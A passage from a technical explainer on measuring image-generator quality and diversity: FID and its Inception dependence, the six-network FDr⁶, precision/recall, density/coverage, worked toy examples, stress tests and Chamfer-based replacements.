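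Diffusion models produced significantly more realistic images than GANs on three of the four datasets, and about equally realistic images of faces. Yet the GANs often had better FIDs. Except on CIFAR-10, no common measure computed with Inception correlated strongly with people's answers.

People saw one image at a time, so their answers reflect only quality, and the GANs' better FIDs could have come from greater diversity. To check, Stein and colleagues used the Vendi Score to measure variety within each ImageNet class. The score of a whole set was unsuitable because it tended to rise with strong guidance even as the images within each class became more alike. They found that diversity did not explain the better FIDs. GigaGAN, for instance, was further from the variety of the training data than most of the diffusion models, but had a better FID.

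The team then computed the Fréchet distance with features from other networks. The distance agreed much better with people's answers when the features came from DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of unlabeled images. A possible reason, based on heat maps, is that Inception's features responded mainly to the one object that determined the predicted class, such as a single piece of furniture in a bedroom, while DINOv2's usually covered the whole scene. Stein and colleagues recommended replacing Inception in all measures of this kind.

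The DINOv2 distance still combines quality and diversity, but gives more weight to quality. Strong guidance made the images of DiT, a diffusion model, more convincing to people but less varied. DiT's distance became worse, as it should when variety falls, but was still very good compared with those of other models. Choosing the feature network by how well the resulting distance agrees with people's judgements of single images may contribute to this imbalance.

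### Better FIDs than real photographs

By 2026, FID no longer separated the best ImageNet generators from real photographs. The FID between the ImageNet validation and training images is 1.68, and Yang and colleagues measured lower values for a dozen existing non-adversarial generators. They then trained generators to minimize FID and reached 0.72.

A training step processes about 1,000 images, too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 features. When the team computed FID from each batch alone, a small one-step generator's FID worsened from 3.31 to 3.84. The team solved this problem by keeping running averages of the feature statistics. Each new batch slightly updates the averages, and FID is computed from the updated values, but only the new images determine how the generator changes. With this method, the same generator reached an FID of 0.81, and larger ones reached 0.72.

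These values do not mean that the images are more realistic than photographs. Training adjusted the generators to match the training set's means and covariances, while the validation set consists of other photographs that were not adjusted in this way.

Yang and colleagues showed 17 participants pairs of grids, each with nine pictures of the same class, and asked which grid had higher visual fidelity. They collected 2,929 votes. Participants preferred the retrained generators to the original versions, so the training had improved quality. But they preferred real photographs to the best generator tested, which had an FID of 0.77; the generator with an FID of 0.72 was not included. The study was small, and nine pictures are too few to show much of a class's diversity.

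Training on FID can also improve images by other measures. In *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) used FID as a reward for SiT, a model related to diffusion. They replaced about 1% of a large set of generated images with new ones and rewarded the model when the updated set had a low FID. FID fell from 8.30 to 5.77, and the distance based on DINOv2, which was not used in training, fell by 28%. When they instead rewarded each image separately, using a network that predicts human preferences, the images lost their variety and FID rose to 34.26.

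### FDr⁶: an average over six networks

Yang and colleagues proposed FDr⁶ to reduce the dependence on Inception. For each of six networks, they compute the Fréchet distance of the generated images from the training images and divide it by that of the validation images:

ratio = distance(generated, training) / distance(validation, training)

FDr⁶ is the average of the six ratios. Real validation images get exactly 1, and a ratio of 2 means the generated images are twice as far from the training data as the validation images are. Averaging the distances without the division would not work, because the distance of the validation images is 0.04 with one network and 56.87 with another.

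The table shows the ratios for pMF-H, a one-step generator, before and after retraining on FID or on the distances from three networks. REPA-E, which generates images in many steps, had the best FDr⁶ of the earlier models.

| | pMF-H | pMF-H, trained on Inception | pMF-H, trained on Inception, MAE and SigLIP 2 | REPA-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 2.29 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 1.17 |
| Inception v3 ratio | 1.37 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
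| ConvNeXt v2 ratio | 1.15 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 1.28 |
| DINOv2 ratio | 5.43 | 3.58 | 1.74 | 2.44 |
| MAE ratio | 6.25 | 3.42 | 0.35 | 2.52 |
| SigLIP 2 ratio | 15.33 | 10.81 | 2.46 | 5.04 |
| CLIP ratio | 11.68 | 10.27 | 5.77 | 6.28 |
| FDr⁶ | 6.87 | 4.86 | 1.89 | 3.04 |

Measured with SigLIP 2 and CLIP, the generator with the lowest FID is more than ten times as far from the training data as real photographs are. The version trained on three networks has a slightly worse FID but a much better FDr⁶, and is the version that people compared with real photographs.

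Its FDr⁶ of 1.89 overstates its quality, because three of the six networks were also its training targets. The average ratio is 1.09 on those three and 2.69 on the other three. That 2.69 is still lower than the 6.09 of the original pMF-H and the 3.33 of REPA-E on the same networks, so the improvement extends to networks not used in training.

FID and FDr⁶ can also move in opposite directions, as they did in the stress test that drove the Inception Score to 660. Yang and colleagues turned JiT-B, which normally takes 50 steps per image, into a one-step generator by training it on FID alone. Its FID improved from 3.71 to 0.76, while its FDr⁶ worsened from 15.65 to 22.48. The move to a single step may have caused part of this decline, which FID did not reflect.

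Yang and colleagues describe FDr⁶ as more robust than FID but not a replacement for human evaluation. The result depends on which networks they include, and all six distances still rely on the Gaussian assumption. They also suspect that there are visible flaws that none of the networks they tried detects. Networks with the largest ratios contribute most to the average. For the original pMF-H, SigLIP 2 and CLIP account for about two-thirds of the total.

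Averaging over networks doesn't separate quality from diversity either. The one-step generators iMF-L and pMF-L have almost the same FDr⁶ (9.06 and 9.09), but iMF-L has higher recall (0.61 compared with 0.56) and pMF-L has higher precision (0.81 compared with 0.79).

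## Measuring quality and diversity apart: precision, recall, density and coverage

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem et al., 2018) compared two GANs that both had an FID of 49 on MNIST. One produced clear images of only some of the digits, while the other produced poor images of all ten. A digit classifier had an average confidence of 96.7% on the clear images and 88.6% on the poor ones. To tell such generators apart, the paper replaced the single distance with a curve that pairs precision, which measures quality, with recall, which measures diversity.

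### The precision-recall curve

The definition looks for something that the real and generated images have in common. Suppose a distribution μ makes up a share β of the real images and a share α of the generated ones:

real = β μ + (1 − β) × what the generator misses

generated = α μ + (1 − α) × what does not belong

The generator then has precision α at recall β. Many choices of μ are usually possible, and the curve consists of the best pairs they allow. If the images fall into separate kinds, with P(i) the share of kind i among real images and Q(i) its share among generated ones, each positive number λ gives one point on the curve:

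α(λ) = Σ min( λ P(i), Q(i) )

β(λ) = α(λ) / λ

For example, a generator might draw 7s in these proportions:

| Kind of 7 | Share of real 7s | Share of generated 7s |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Crossed | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| With a serif | 0.1 | 0 |
| Illegible | 0 | 0.2 |

At λ = 1, the sum is 0.6 + 0.1, so precision and recall are both 0.7. At λ = 7/6, precision is 0.8 and recall 0.69. At λ = 1/3, precision is 0.3 and recall 0.9.

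The ends of the curve show the limits on precision and recall. Precision never exceeds 0.8, because a fifth of the generated 7s are illegible and match nothing real. Recall never exceeds 0.9, because the generator produces no 7s with serifs. Between the ends, the curve reflects a shortage of crossed 7s and a surplus of plain ones. This mismatch can count as missing diversity or as unwanted output, and λ sets the weight of each interpretation. All the points describe one generator at one setting, unlike a truncation curve, where each point comes from a different setting.

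Real images do not come sorted into kinds, so Sajjadi and colleagues pooled the Inception feature vectors of both sets and clustered them into 20 groups, which served as the kinds. The clustering is partly random, so they averaged the curves from several runs. For the two GANs with an FID of 49, the curves cross at a recall of about 0.6. Below that recall, the generator with few digits has higher precision than the one with all ten, and above it the order is reversed.

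### Why the middle of the curve matters

Most later work reports only the two ends of the curve. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, argue for keeping the whole curve, because the ends depend only on which images can occur, not on how often they do. If half of real 7s are crossed but only one in a hundred generated 7s is, the highest precision and the highest recall are both 1, but at λ = 1 both are only 0.51.

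They illustrate this with points drawn from four clusters, which hold 20%, 20%, 60% and 0% of the real points and 0%, 50%, 10% and 40% of the generated ones. If we ignore the clusters' thin tails, the highest precision is 0.6 and the highest recall is 0.8, which might suggest a mediocre generator. But at λ = 1, both values are only 0.3.

The tails cause a further difficulty because a bell curve never reaches zero. In theory, the maximum precision and maximum recall for two bell curves are therefore both 1, however far apart the curves are. Estimates of these maximums, at the ends of the precision-recall curve, depend on extremely rare images that a finite sample hardly contains. Sykes and colleagues recommend that anyone who needs just two numbers take them from slightly inside those ends, for instance the precision at a recall of 5%.

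Estimating a whole curve is harder than estimating its ends. Simon, Webster and Rabin (2019), in *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation*, extended the definition to distributions without separate kinds and linked it to classifiers that try to separate real from generated images. The precision α(λ) is the lowest value that any classifier can reach for

λ × (share of real images it labels generated) + (share of generated images it labels real)

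Their method trains a neural network for every point on the curve. Sykes and colleagues use classifiers that label an image according to its nearest neighbours, which takes much less computation. *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning* (2025) takes several copies of a model, trained from different starting points, and compares their curves at the same levels of recall. This shows how much of a difference between two curves could be due to chance in training.

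### Balls around feature vectors

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, measure the two ends directly. This is the version that most papers now mean by precision and recall. The calculation has five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of real and generated images, and compute a feature vector for each.
2. For each real image, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real images.
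3. Draw a ball with that radius around the image's feature vector. Together, the balls form the estimated region of real images.
4. Do the same for the generated images, using distances between generated images only.
5. Count how many images of each set fall inside the other set's region.

The two measures are the resulting shares:

precision = generated images inside at least one real ball / all generated images

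recall = real images inside at least one generated ball / all real images

The balls are small where images lie close together and large where images are sparse, so nobody has to choose a fixed distance at which an image counts as realistic. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues checked the method on clusters of points in a plane. The real points formed five clusters, and the generator covered between one and ten. Precision and recall were correct in every case. For example, when the generator covered all ten clusters, half the generated points were in clusters with no real points, so precision should be 0.5 and recall 1.

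### Truncation in StyleGAN

Their main test used StyleGAN, trained on FFHQ faces. StyleGAN converts each latent vector into an intermediate vector, and truncation pulls that vector towards the average one. A setting ψ controls the strength of truncation. At ψ = 1 there is no truncation, and at ψ = 0 every face comes from the average vector.

At ψ = 0, precision was high and recall was zero. As ψ rose towards 1, precision fell and recall rose, matching the trade-off visible in the images. The clustering method of Sajjadi and colleagues failed this test because its precision and recall rose together. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that truncation packs many generated faces into a small part of the feature space, where they form clusters that contain no real images, and that this makes the method's precision too low.

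They also compared four versions of StyleGAN that differed in truncation and training time.

| Version | Appearance of the faces | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good, but very alike | Highest | Lowest | Poor |
| B | Slightly worse, more varied | Lower than A | Higher than A | Close to D |
| C | More varied still, some distorted | Lower than B | Higher than B | Best |
| D | Varied, nearly all flawed | Much lower than C | Similar to C | Close to B |

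B and D have almost the same FID, but it is hard to think of a use for which D would be better. Precision and recall clearly show the difference between them.

Researchers who pick the version of a model with the best FID may unintentionally choose diversity over quality. In experiments with StyleGAN, removing a layer designed to increase variety raised precision and lowered recall, and the configurations with high recall tended to have better FID.

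The opposite can happen within a single class. BigGAN's recall was very low for lemons and broccoli, but its FID was good for both. Real photographs of lemons resemble one another, so a generator can miss much of their variety and still stay close to them on average.

One of the team's truncation methods shows a limit of recall. It replaced a random share of the intermediate vectors with the average vector, so the larger the share, the more often StyleGAN produced the same good face. Precision rose, as expected, but recall rose slightly too. The remaining faces still spanned the same range, and because there were fewer of them, the ball around each was larger. Recall measures how widely the generated images spread and depends little on how often the generator repeats itself.

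Sykes and colleagues repeated the truncation experiment with StyleGAN2 and again found that precision mostly fell as ψ rose. They also tried a variant of precision that counts a generated image only if its own ball contains a real one. This variant dropped to 0 at ψ = 0, because the balls around near-identical faces have almost no volume. They consider 0 correct, since a single repeated face has no overlap with the full distribution of faces. But the high value that ordinary precision gives at ψ = 0 is more useful for judging whether individual faces look real.

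### Density and coverage

The radius of each ball depends on the distance to a neighbour, so an isolated image gets a very large ball. If a real image is an outlier, poor generated images may fall inside its ball and raise precision. If a generated image is an outlier, its ball may contain many real images that the generator cannot reproduce, which raises recall.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, therefore proposed density, as a replacement for precision, and coverage, as a replacement for recall. For N real and M generated images:

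density = (1 / kM) × total, over all generated images, of the number of real balls each one falls in

coverage = real balls that contain at least one generated image / N

Density and coverage both use balls around real images only, because generated sets contain more outliers than real ones. Generators tend to produce many unrealistic images that differ greatly from one another. Using balls around real images also saves computing time because, as *CADMA* (2026) points out, researchers can build them once and reuse them for every generator.

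Real outliers still have large balls, but these inflate density less than precision. A generated image that falls only in an outlier's ball counts fully towards precision but adds only 1/k to the total for density (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025, *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*). An image surrounded by many real ones can fall in more than k balls, so density can exceed 1.

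To test how generated outliers affect recall and coverage, Naeem and colleagues took StyleGAN images of CelebA faces and LSUN bedrooms and set aside the roughly one in eleven that were farthest from their neighbours. These images looked more distorted than the rest. Putting them back raised recall by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, but raised coverage by less than 2%.

Coverage also responded better than recall to a gradual loss of variety. Naeem and colleagues used real MNIST digits in place of a generator's output and steadily increased the share of 0s. Coverage fell throughout, but recall did not reflect the loss until 0s made up more than 90% of the set.

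In a repeat of the StyleGAN truncation test, density fell and coverage rose as truncation weakened, and density changed more than precision did. Truncation can also reduce diversity without improving quality. For a variational autoencoder (a non-adversarial generator) trained on MNIST, truncation lowered coverage from 0.411 to 0.291 but barely changed density, which went from 0.208 to 0.205.

### Five real and five generated points

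To see how the four measures work, suppose each image has a single feature, the real images lie at 0, 1, 3, 4 and 6 on a line, and k = 1. The ball around each image then extends to that image's nearest neighbour.

| Real image | Distance to nearest real neighbour | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 to 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 to 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 to 8 |

A collapsed generator produces 3.3, 3.4, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. All five points lie in the balls around 3 and 4 and in no others. Precision is therefore 1, density is 10/5 = 2, and coverage is 2/5 = 0.4. The generated points are 0.1 apart, so their own balls cover only 3.2 to 3.8. No real image lies in that range, so recall is 0.

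A noisy generator produces −5, −2, 2.5, 10 and 14. Only 2.5 falls in a real image's ball, the one around 3, so precision, density and coverage are all 0.2. But the nearest generated neighbour of 2.5 is −2, at a distance of 4.5, so the ball around 2.5 runs from −2 to 7 and contains all five real images. Recall is therefore 1, its maximum, even though only one generated point is near the real ones.

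The next table adds a good generator and one that shows within-class collapse. The last column gives the Inception Score for a classifier that assigns with certainty every number below 2 to one class and every number above 2 to another.

| Generator | Points | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.4, 1.2, 2.8, 4.3, 5.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.96 |
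| Collapsed | 3.3, 3.4, 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Collapsed within each class | 0.4, 0.5, 3.4, 3.5, 3.6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.96 |
| Noisy | −5, −2, 2.5, 10, 14 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.96 |

Density is higher for both collapsed generators than for the good one because their points crowd into a place where the balls around real images overlap. A density above 1 therefore does not indicate better quality. Coverage is also too high for the generator that collapsed within each class. A ball counts as covered if it contains one generated image, so two tight groups of points cover four of the five balls. Recall detects this collapse, which coverage misses, but only coverage gives the noisy generator an accurate score.

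Density divides by k so that an outlier among the real images affects it less. Adding a real image at 20 creates a ball that contains the noisy generator's points at 10 and 14. With k = 2, this doubles precision from 0.4 to 0.8 but raises density only from 0.5 to 0.7. With k = 1, density is as sensitive to the outlier as precision, and both rise from 0.2 to 0.6.

### What the Inception Score leaves out

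The real data in this example also have an Inception Score of 1.96, so the score cannot distinguish them from the images of the good generator, the noisy one or the one that collapsed within each class. Precision detects the noisy generator because it compares generated images with real ones, while recall reveals the within-class collapse because it uses distances between images instead of their labels.

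Sajjadi and colleagues found two GANs that had both collapsed to generating only 1s. The two are equally bad if judged by class labels alone, but one had slightly higher recall on its precision-recall curve. Its 1s were tilted at various angles, while the other's were all upright.

In another test, they used five CIFAR-10 classes as the real data and real photographs from a growing number of classes in place of the generator's output. Using four classes lowered recall and using six lowered precision, but the FIDs of these two sets were similar. The Inception Score generally rose as they added classes, even classes missing from the reference data.

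The contrast is less sharp when classes account for most of the variety. Across many GANs and variational autoencoders trained on MNIST, Sajjadi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.83 between their summary of precision and the entropy of individual label distributions, and of 0.89 between recall and the entropy of the average label distribution. For digits, then, the two entropies behind the Inception Score contain much of the same information as precision and recall, but subtracting one entropy from the other to compute the score loses that information.

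The balls can also help to find individual bad images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues define a realism score for a generated image g:

R(g) = largest value, over real images r, of (radius of r's ball / distance from g to r)

A score of at least 1 means that g lies inside a real ball. The calculation excludes the half of the balls with the largest radii, because one outlier could make a single image's score very wrong. BigGAN images with high scores usually showed a clear object, while those with low scores often showed a distorted one. An image's contribution to the Inception Score cannot be used to judge that image's quality in this way, because it depends only on the image's label distribution.

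Like the Inception Score, precision and recall do not detect copying. A generator that reproduces the real images exactly scores 1 on both precision and recall, because every copy lies at the centre of a ball. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) found that all the paired measures they tested fail many simple checks.

### Choices that change the numbers

A precision of 0.8 means little without the value of k, the feature network and the number of images. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) varied k while comparing 10,000 images from iMF-XL/2, a non-adversarial one-step generator, with 10,000 real ImageNet photographs. They used Inception features. The last column of the table gives the coverage that a perfect generator would have on average.

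| k | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage | Coverage of a perfect generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 1.06 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column follows from a formula that Naeem and colleagues proved. The ball around a real image contains no generated image only if that real image's k nearest neighbours, in both sets combined, are all real. If the generator is perfect and the sets are equally large, each neighbour is as likely to be generated as real, so the chance that all k are real is about 1/2^k. Expected coverage is therefore about 1 − 1/2^k.

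A coverage of 0.50 at k = 1 is as good as a perfect generator's, even though it looks poor. iMF-XL/2 matches the perfect generator at every k in the table, so coverage, with these features and this many images, cannot detect what iMF-XL/2 still lacks.

Naeem and colleagues recommend k = 5 with 10,000 images, which gives a perfect generator a coverage of about 0.97. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose k = 3 because it usually kept precision and recall away from 0 and 1, and they used 50,000 images, the usual number for FID. Sykes and colleagues let k grow with the square root of the number of images, so k is 100 for 10,000 images. They proved that their nearest-neighbour estimate of the curve then approaches the true curve, on average, as the sample grows, provided that the classifier is built and tested on separate images.

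Precision and recall have no such formula for a perfect generator. When Naeem and colleagues drew the real and generated sets from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian distribution, precision was 0.68 and recall 0.67, while density was 1.06 and coverage 0.97. Sykes and colleagues compared two sets of pictures made by the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the same prompt and settings, and measured a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.74. It therefore helps to report a generator's values alongside those for a second set of real images, as Yang and colleagues did with the ImageNet validation photographs.

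The number of images matters most when the two sets differ in size. With k = 1 and 10,000 images in each set, a perfect generator has an expected coverage of 0.50. Raising the number of generated images to 50,000 increases the same generator's expected coverage to 0.83. Density should average 1 for a perfect generator at any sample size, but *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that it becomes unreliable as the number of samples grows.

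The feature network can change the result even more. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, and got very similar results with Inception, but both networks were trained on photographs. For handwritten digits generated by DCGAN, an early GAN, Naeem and colleagues measured a density of 0.047 with VGG-16, although the digits looked good. When they replaced the trained weights with random ones, density rose to 0.491. For spoken digits turned into images of their sound frequencies, the same change raised recall from 0.029 to 0.572.

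Vashist and colleagues also evaluated two GANs with DINOv2 features, k = 1 and 100,000 generated images. BigGAN had a precision of 0.12 and a recall of 0.06, and StyleGAN-XL had 0.08 and 0.18. Compared with figures for k = 3 and Inception features, these low values would wrongly suggest complete failure. Compared with each other, they show that StyleGAN-XL covers more of the real photographs, but fewer of its images fall close to one. StyleGAN-XL also has the better FID, 2.09 compared with BigGAN's 6.67, so FID alone would not reveal its lower precision.

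Researchers have not settled on one way to compute precision and recall. Two papers from July 2026 both report metrics under these names, but *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) uses Inception features with k = 3, while *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) uses DINOv2 features with k = 5. The latter also applies a stricter rule, counting an image only if it lies inside the ball of its single nearest neighbour in the other set.

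## Where the paired measures fail, and their proposed replacements

Nobody knows the true precision or recall of a generator trained on photographs, so it is hard to prove that a measured value is wrong. Räisä and colleagues therefore used artificial data, such as points drawn from Gaussians, for which they could work out how a good measure should behave. They tested six pairs of measures, including precision and recall, and density and coverage. Every measure failed at least 12 of the 30 criteria.

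### Six requirements and 30 criteria

The criteria come from a list of what Räisä and colleagues require of any measure of generated data:

- Purpose: it gives useful, interpretable information about how real and generated data differ.
- Settings: it has few of them, and their effects are clear.
- Data: it needs no more real data than the user has (they set the limit at 1,000 examples).
- Bounds: it has a clear worst value and a clear best value.
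- Invariance: it stays the same under changes that do not affect quality, such as a change of units.
- Computation: it runs in reasonable time.

They turned all but the last into pass-or-fail criteria for 15 experiments. In one experiment, the real data are 1,000 points from a Gaussian, and the generated data come from the same Gaussian with its mean shifted by varying amounts. To meet the purpose criterion, a measure must trace a bell-shaped curve whose peak, at zero shift, is at least 0.2 above both ends. To meet the bounds criterion, it must come within 0.05 of 1 at zero shift and within 0.05 of 0 at the ends. Each criterion must hold in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions. All twelve measures met the purpose criterion, but only four met the bounds criterion. The table gives each measure's total number of passes.

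| Pair | Passes for the quality measure | Passes for the diversity measure |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 11 | 9 |
| Density and coverage | 18 | 13 |
| α-precision and β-recall | 11 | 9 |
| Precision cover and recall cover | 10 | 13 |
| Symmetric precision and recall | 10 | 9 |
| Probabilistic precision and recall | 13 | 10 |

The last four pairs use balls differently. α-precision and β-recall start from one large ball around a chosen share of the points. Precision cover and recall cover count a ball only if it contains several points. The symmetric pair uses balls around both sets and takes the lower result, and the probabilistic pair gives each ball a gradual edge instead of a sharp one.

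Some measures fail at their basic task. When nine of ten clusters gradually disappeared from the generated data, coverage fell as it should, but recall did not fall soon enough. A single outlier made both precision and recall fail. In another experiment, where the real points formed two separate clusters and the generated points formed one broad cluster over both, all six diversity measures failed the purpose criterion. All twelve measures also failed the data criterion, because their scores were still changing after 1,000 points.

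### How distances mislead in many dimensions

All twelve measures failed to reliably detect a large difference in a single dimension. The generated points were 6 standard deviations away from the real ones in that dimension and had the same distribution as the real ones in up to 1,000 others. With one other dimension, this shift raises the typical distance between a real and a generated point from 2 to 6.3. With 1,000 others, it raises the distance only from 44.7 to 45.1, so random differences in the other dimensions hide the shift.

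Balls can also be far too large. In one experiment, the real points lie on a sphere of radius 1 in 128 dimensions, and some of the generated sets lie on a sphere of radius 0.1 inside it. The two sets do not overlap, so every measure should be close to 0. But random directions in 128 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so real points are typically 1.41 apart, and even nearest neighbours among 1,000 points are about 1.2 apart. Each generated point is only about 1 from every real point, so it falls inside every real ball. As a result, precision is 1 and density is about 200. Only symmetric precision and recall, whose designers discovered this problem, met both criteria.

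Räisä and colleagues suspect that better measures will have to go beyond Euclidean distance.

### Objections to the tests, and advice for users

Artificial points are very different from photographs, but Räisä and colleagues argue that simple data let them isolate one fault at a time, and that a measure that fails on simple data is unlikely to work on complex data. They accept that some experiments may be irrelevant to a given use or even flawed. For example, they designed a test about rounded numbers for tables of data, and it matters little for images. But every measure fails so many criteria that it would still fall short if a few were removed. They agree that an imperfect measure can be useful, and they do not want reviewers to reject every new measure that fails a check.

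Salvy and colleagues reran the experiments with the original code, and seven of the 360 results changed because the program chose new random numbers in each session. They also consider some thresholds too strict. Their own diversity measure, for example, failed one criterion with a score of 0.947 when the minimum was 0.95. Small differences between the totals in the table therefore mean little, but seven changes are too few to explain why every measure failed so often.

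The main advice for users is not to rely on any of these measures to decide whether a generator is good in absolute terms. Räisä and colleagues recommend precision and the probabilistic pair for detecting missing or invented clusters, but advise against precision, recall and symmetric precision when outliers matter. Whether to use precision therefore depends on whether the user is more worried about clusters or outliers. When several measures are suitable, they suggest computing all of them to see whether the results agree.

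### Two pentagons with perfect scores

Vashist and colleagues show that oversized balls can cause errors even in two dimensions. In their example, five real points form a regular pentagon, each at distance 1 from the centre. The generated points form a slightly larger pentagon, turned by 36 degrees, plus one point at the centre.

Neighbouring real points are 1.18 apart, so with k = 1 every real ball has a radius of 1.18. The generated point in the centre lies in all five balls. Each of the other five generated points is 0.66 from its two nearest real points, so it lies in both of their balls. Precision and coverage are therefore 1, and density is (5 + 5 × 2)/6 = 2.5. The balls around the generated points have a radius of 1.12 and together contain all the real points, so recall is 1 too.

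The Fréchet distance, which FID and FDr⁶ also use, is 0 because the larger pentagon is sized so that both sets have the same mean and covariance.

With so few points, each ball is about as large as the whole figure. In a plane, more points would shrink the balls, but the spheres in 128 dimensions show that balls can remain too large even with 1,000 points.

### Damaged photographs and small samples

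In the same paper, Vashist and colleagues tested whether the measures respond to visible damage. They compressed 5,000 photographs with part of Stable Diffusion, added noise to the compressed versions and restored them. They compared the damaged photographs with the originals, using DINOv2 features and k = 3. From the weakest to the strongest noise, precision and recall stayed at 1.00, coverage fell from 1.00 to 0.99 and density fell from 1.21 to 1.18.

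This test is unusually lenient because the reference set contains the original of every damaged photograph, whereas a generator's images have no such originals. A damaged photograph counts as realistic if it is closer to its original than the original's third-nearest neighbour is. The scores also changed more in a repeat with ImageNet photographs and Inception features, where density fell from 1.13 to 0.93 and precision from 1.00 to 0.96.

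Vashist and colleagues also computed FID between samples of real ImageNet photographs and the full training set of 1.2 million. It was 4.13 for 10,000 photographs, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000, though these values partly reflect FID's bias in small samples. They conclude that a low FID does not prove that a generator has learned the full variety of the data, since fewer than 1% of the photographs are enough to produce one. A set of 50,000 images made up of five copies each of 10,000 photographs had an FID of 3.47, compared with 6.67 for BigGAN.

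### Chamfer-Fidelity and Chamfer-Coverage

Vashist and colleagues propose dropping the balls and averaging distances directly. For two sets of feature vectors A and B, let

d(A, B) = average, over all a in A, of the mean distance from a to its K nearest neighbours in B

Their two measures apply this in opposite directions:

Chamfer-Fidelity = d(generated, real)

Chamfer-Coverage = d(real, generated)

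Lower values are better for both measures. With K = 1, the pentagons get a Chamfer-Fidelity of 0.72 and a Chamfer-Coverage of 0.66, so the measures detect the difference. The next table applies them to the previous section's single-feature example, where the real images lie at 0, 1, 3, 4 and 6.

| Generator | Points | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.4, 1.2, 2.8, 4.3, 5.5 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
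| Collapsed | 3.3, 3.4, 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 | 0.38 | 1.70 |
| Collapsed within each class | 0.4, 0.5, 3.4, 3.5, 3.6 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Noisy | −5, −2, 2.5, 10, 14 | 3.90 | 1.80 |

Chamfer-Coverage detects both kinds of collapse, and Chamfer-Fidelity detects the noise. But Chamfer-Coverage also depends partly on image quality. The noisy generator has the worst Chamfer-Coverage because its poor images are far from every real image.

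In the test with damaged photographs, Chamfer-Fidelity rose steadily from 31.4 to 35.0. It also depends less on the number of neighbours than precision does. For iMF-XL/2, raising this number from 1 to 100 increased Chamfer-Fidelity by about 44%, from 10.5 to 15.1, while precision nearly doubled.

Another test used real photographs instead of generated ones and raised the share drawn from 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 10% to 90%. Recall rose slightly, from 0.71 to 0.74, although the set had become much less balanced. Chamfer-Coverage worsened, as it should have, from 10.1 to 11.1.

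The new measures have no fixed scale, however. Exact copies of the real images score 0, but new real photographs score higher. Compared with 10,000 ImageNet photographs, another 10,000 real ones had a Chamfer-Fidelity of 10.59, while images from iMF-XL/2 had 10.50. By this measure, the generated images were slightly more realistic than the photographs, possibly because they were more typical.

Chamfer-Coverage also improves when the user generates more images. When real photographs were used in place of generated images, the score fell from 10.57 for 10,000 images to 9.56 for 50,000. Vashist and colleagues consider this a strength, since a denser set leaves fewer gaps. But the score changes even though the source of the images does not, so two generators' scores are comparable only if both produced the same number of images.

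### BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL against diffusion

The paper's main comparison uses 100,000 generated and 100,000 real ImageNet images. Vashist and colleagues scaled the DINOv2 feature vectors to length 1 and multiplied the distances by 100, so two vectors at right angles are 141 apart. In the table, DiT-XL/2 is a diffusion model and IMM is a non-adversarial generator that generates images in only a few steps.

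| Generator | FID | Precision | Recall | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 6.67 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 81.8 | 70.7 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 76.2 | 62.6 |
| IMM, 1 step | 8.11 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 80.5 | 60.0 |
| IMM, 8 steps | 1.69 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 63.6 | 54.9 |
| DiT-XL/2, 250 steps | 1.92 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 58.0 | 53.9 |

StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 have similar FIDs, but DiT-XL/2 does much better on both Chamfer distances. Vashist and colleagues attribute the two GANs' poor Chamfer-Coverage to mode collapse. The GANs' low recall supports this, but their images are also far from real ones, which worsens Chamfer-Coverage.

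BigGAN has higher precision than StyleGAN-XL but worse Chamfer-Fidelity, so the two measures rank the GANs' image quality differently. One possible reason is that Chamfer-Fidelity, unlike precision, depends on how far bad images are from real ones, so a few very bad images can raise it considerably. The paper has no human evaluation that could show which ranking is right.

IMM with one step has higher recall than DiT-XL/2 but worse Chamfer-Coverage. Vashist and colleagues treat this as a failure of recall, because the one-step images are worse on every other measure. But recall should not depend on image quality, and a generator can produce poor images that are widely spread. IMM's Chamfer-Coverage might equally be worse because its images are poor.

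### Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage

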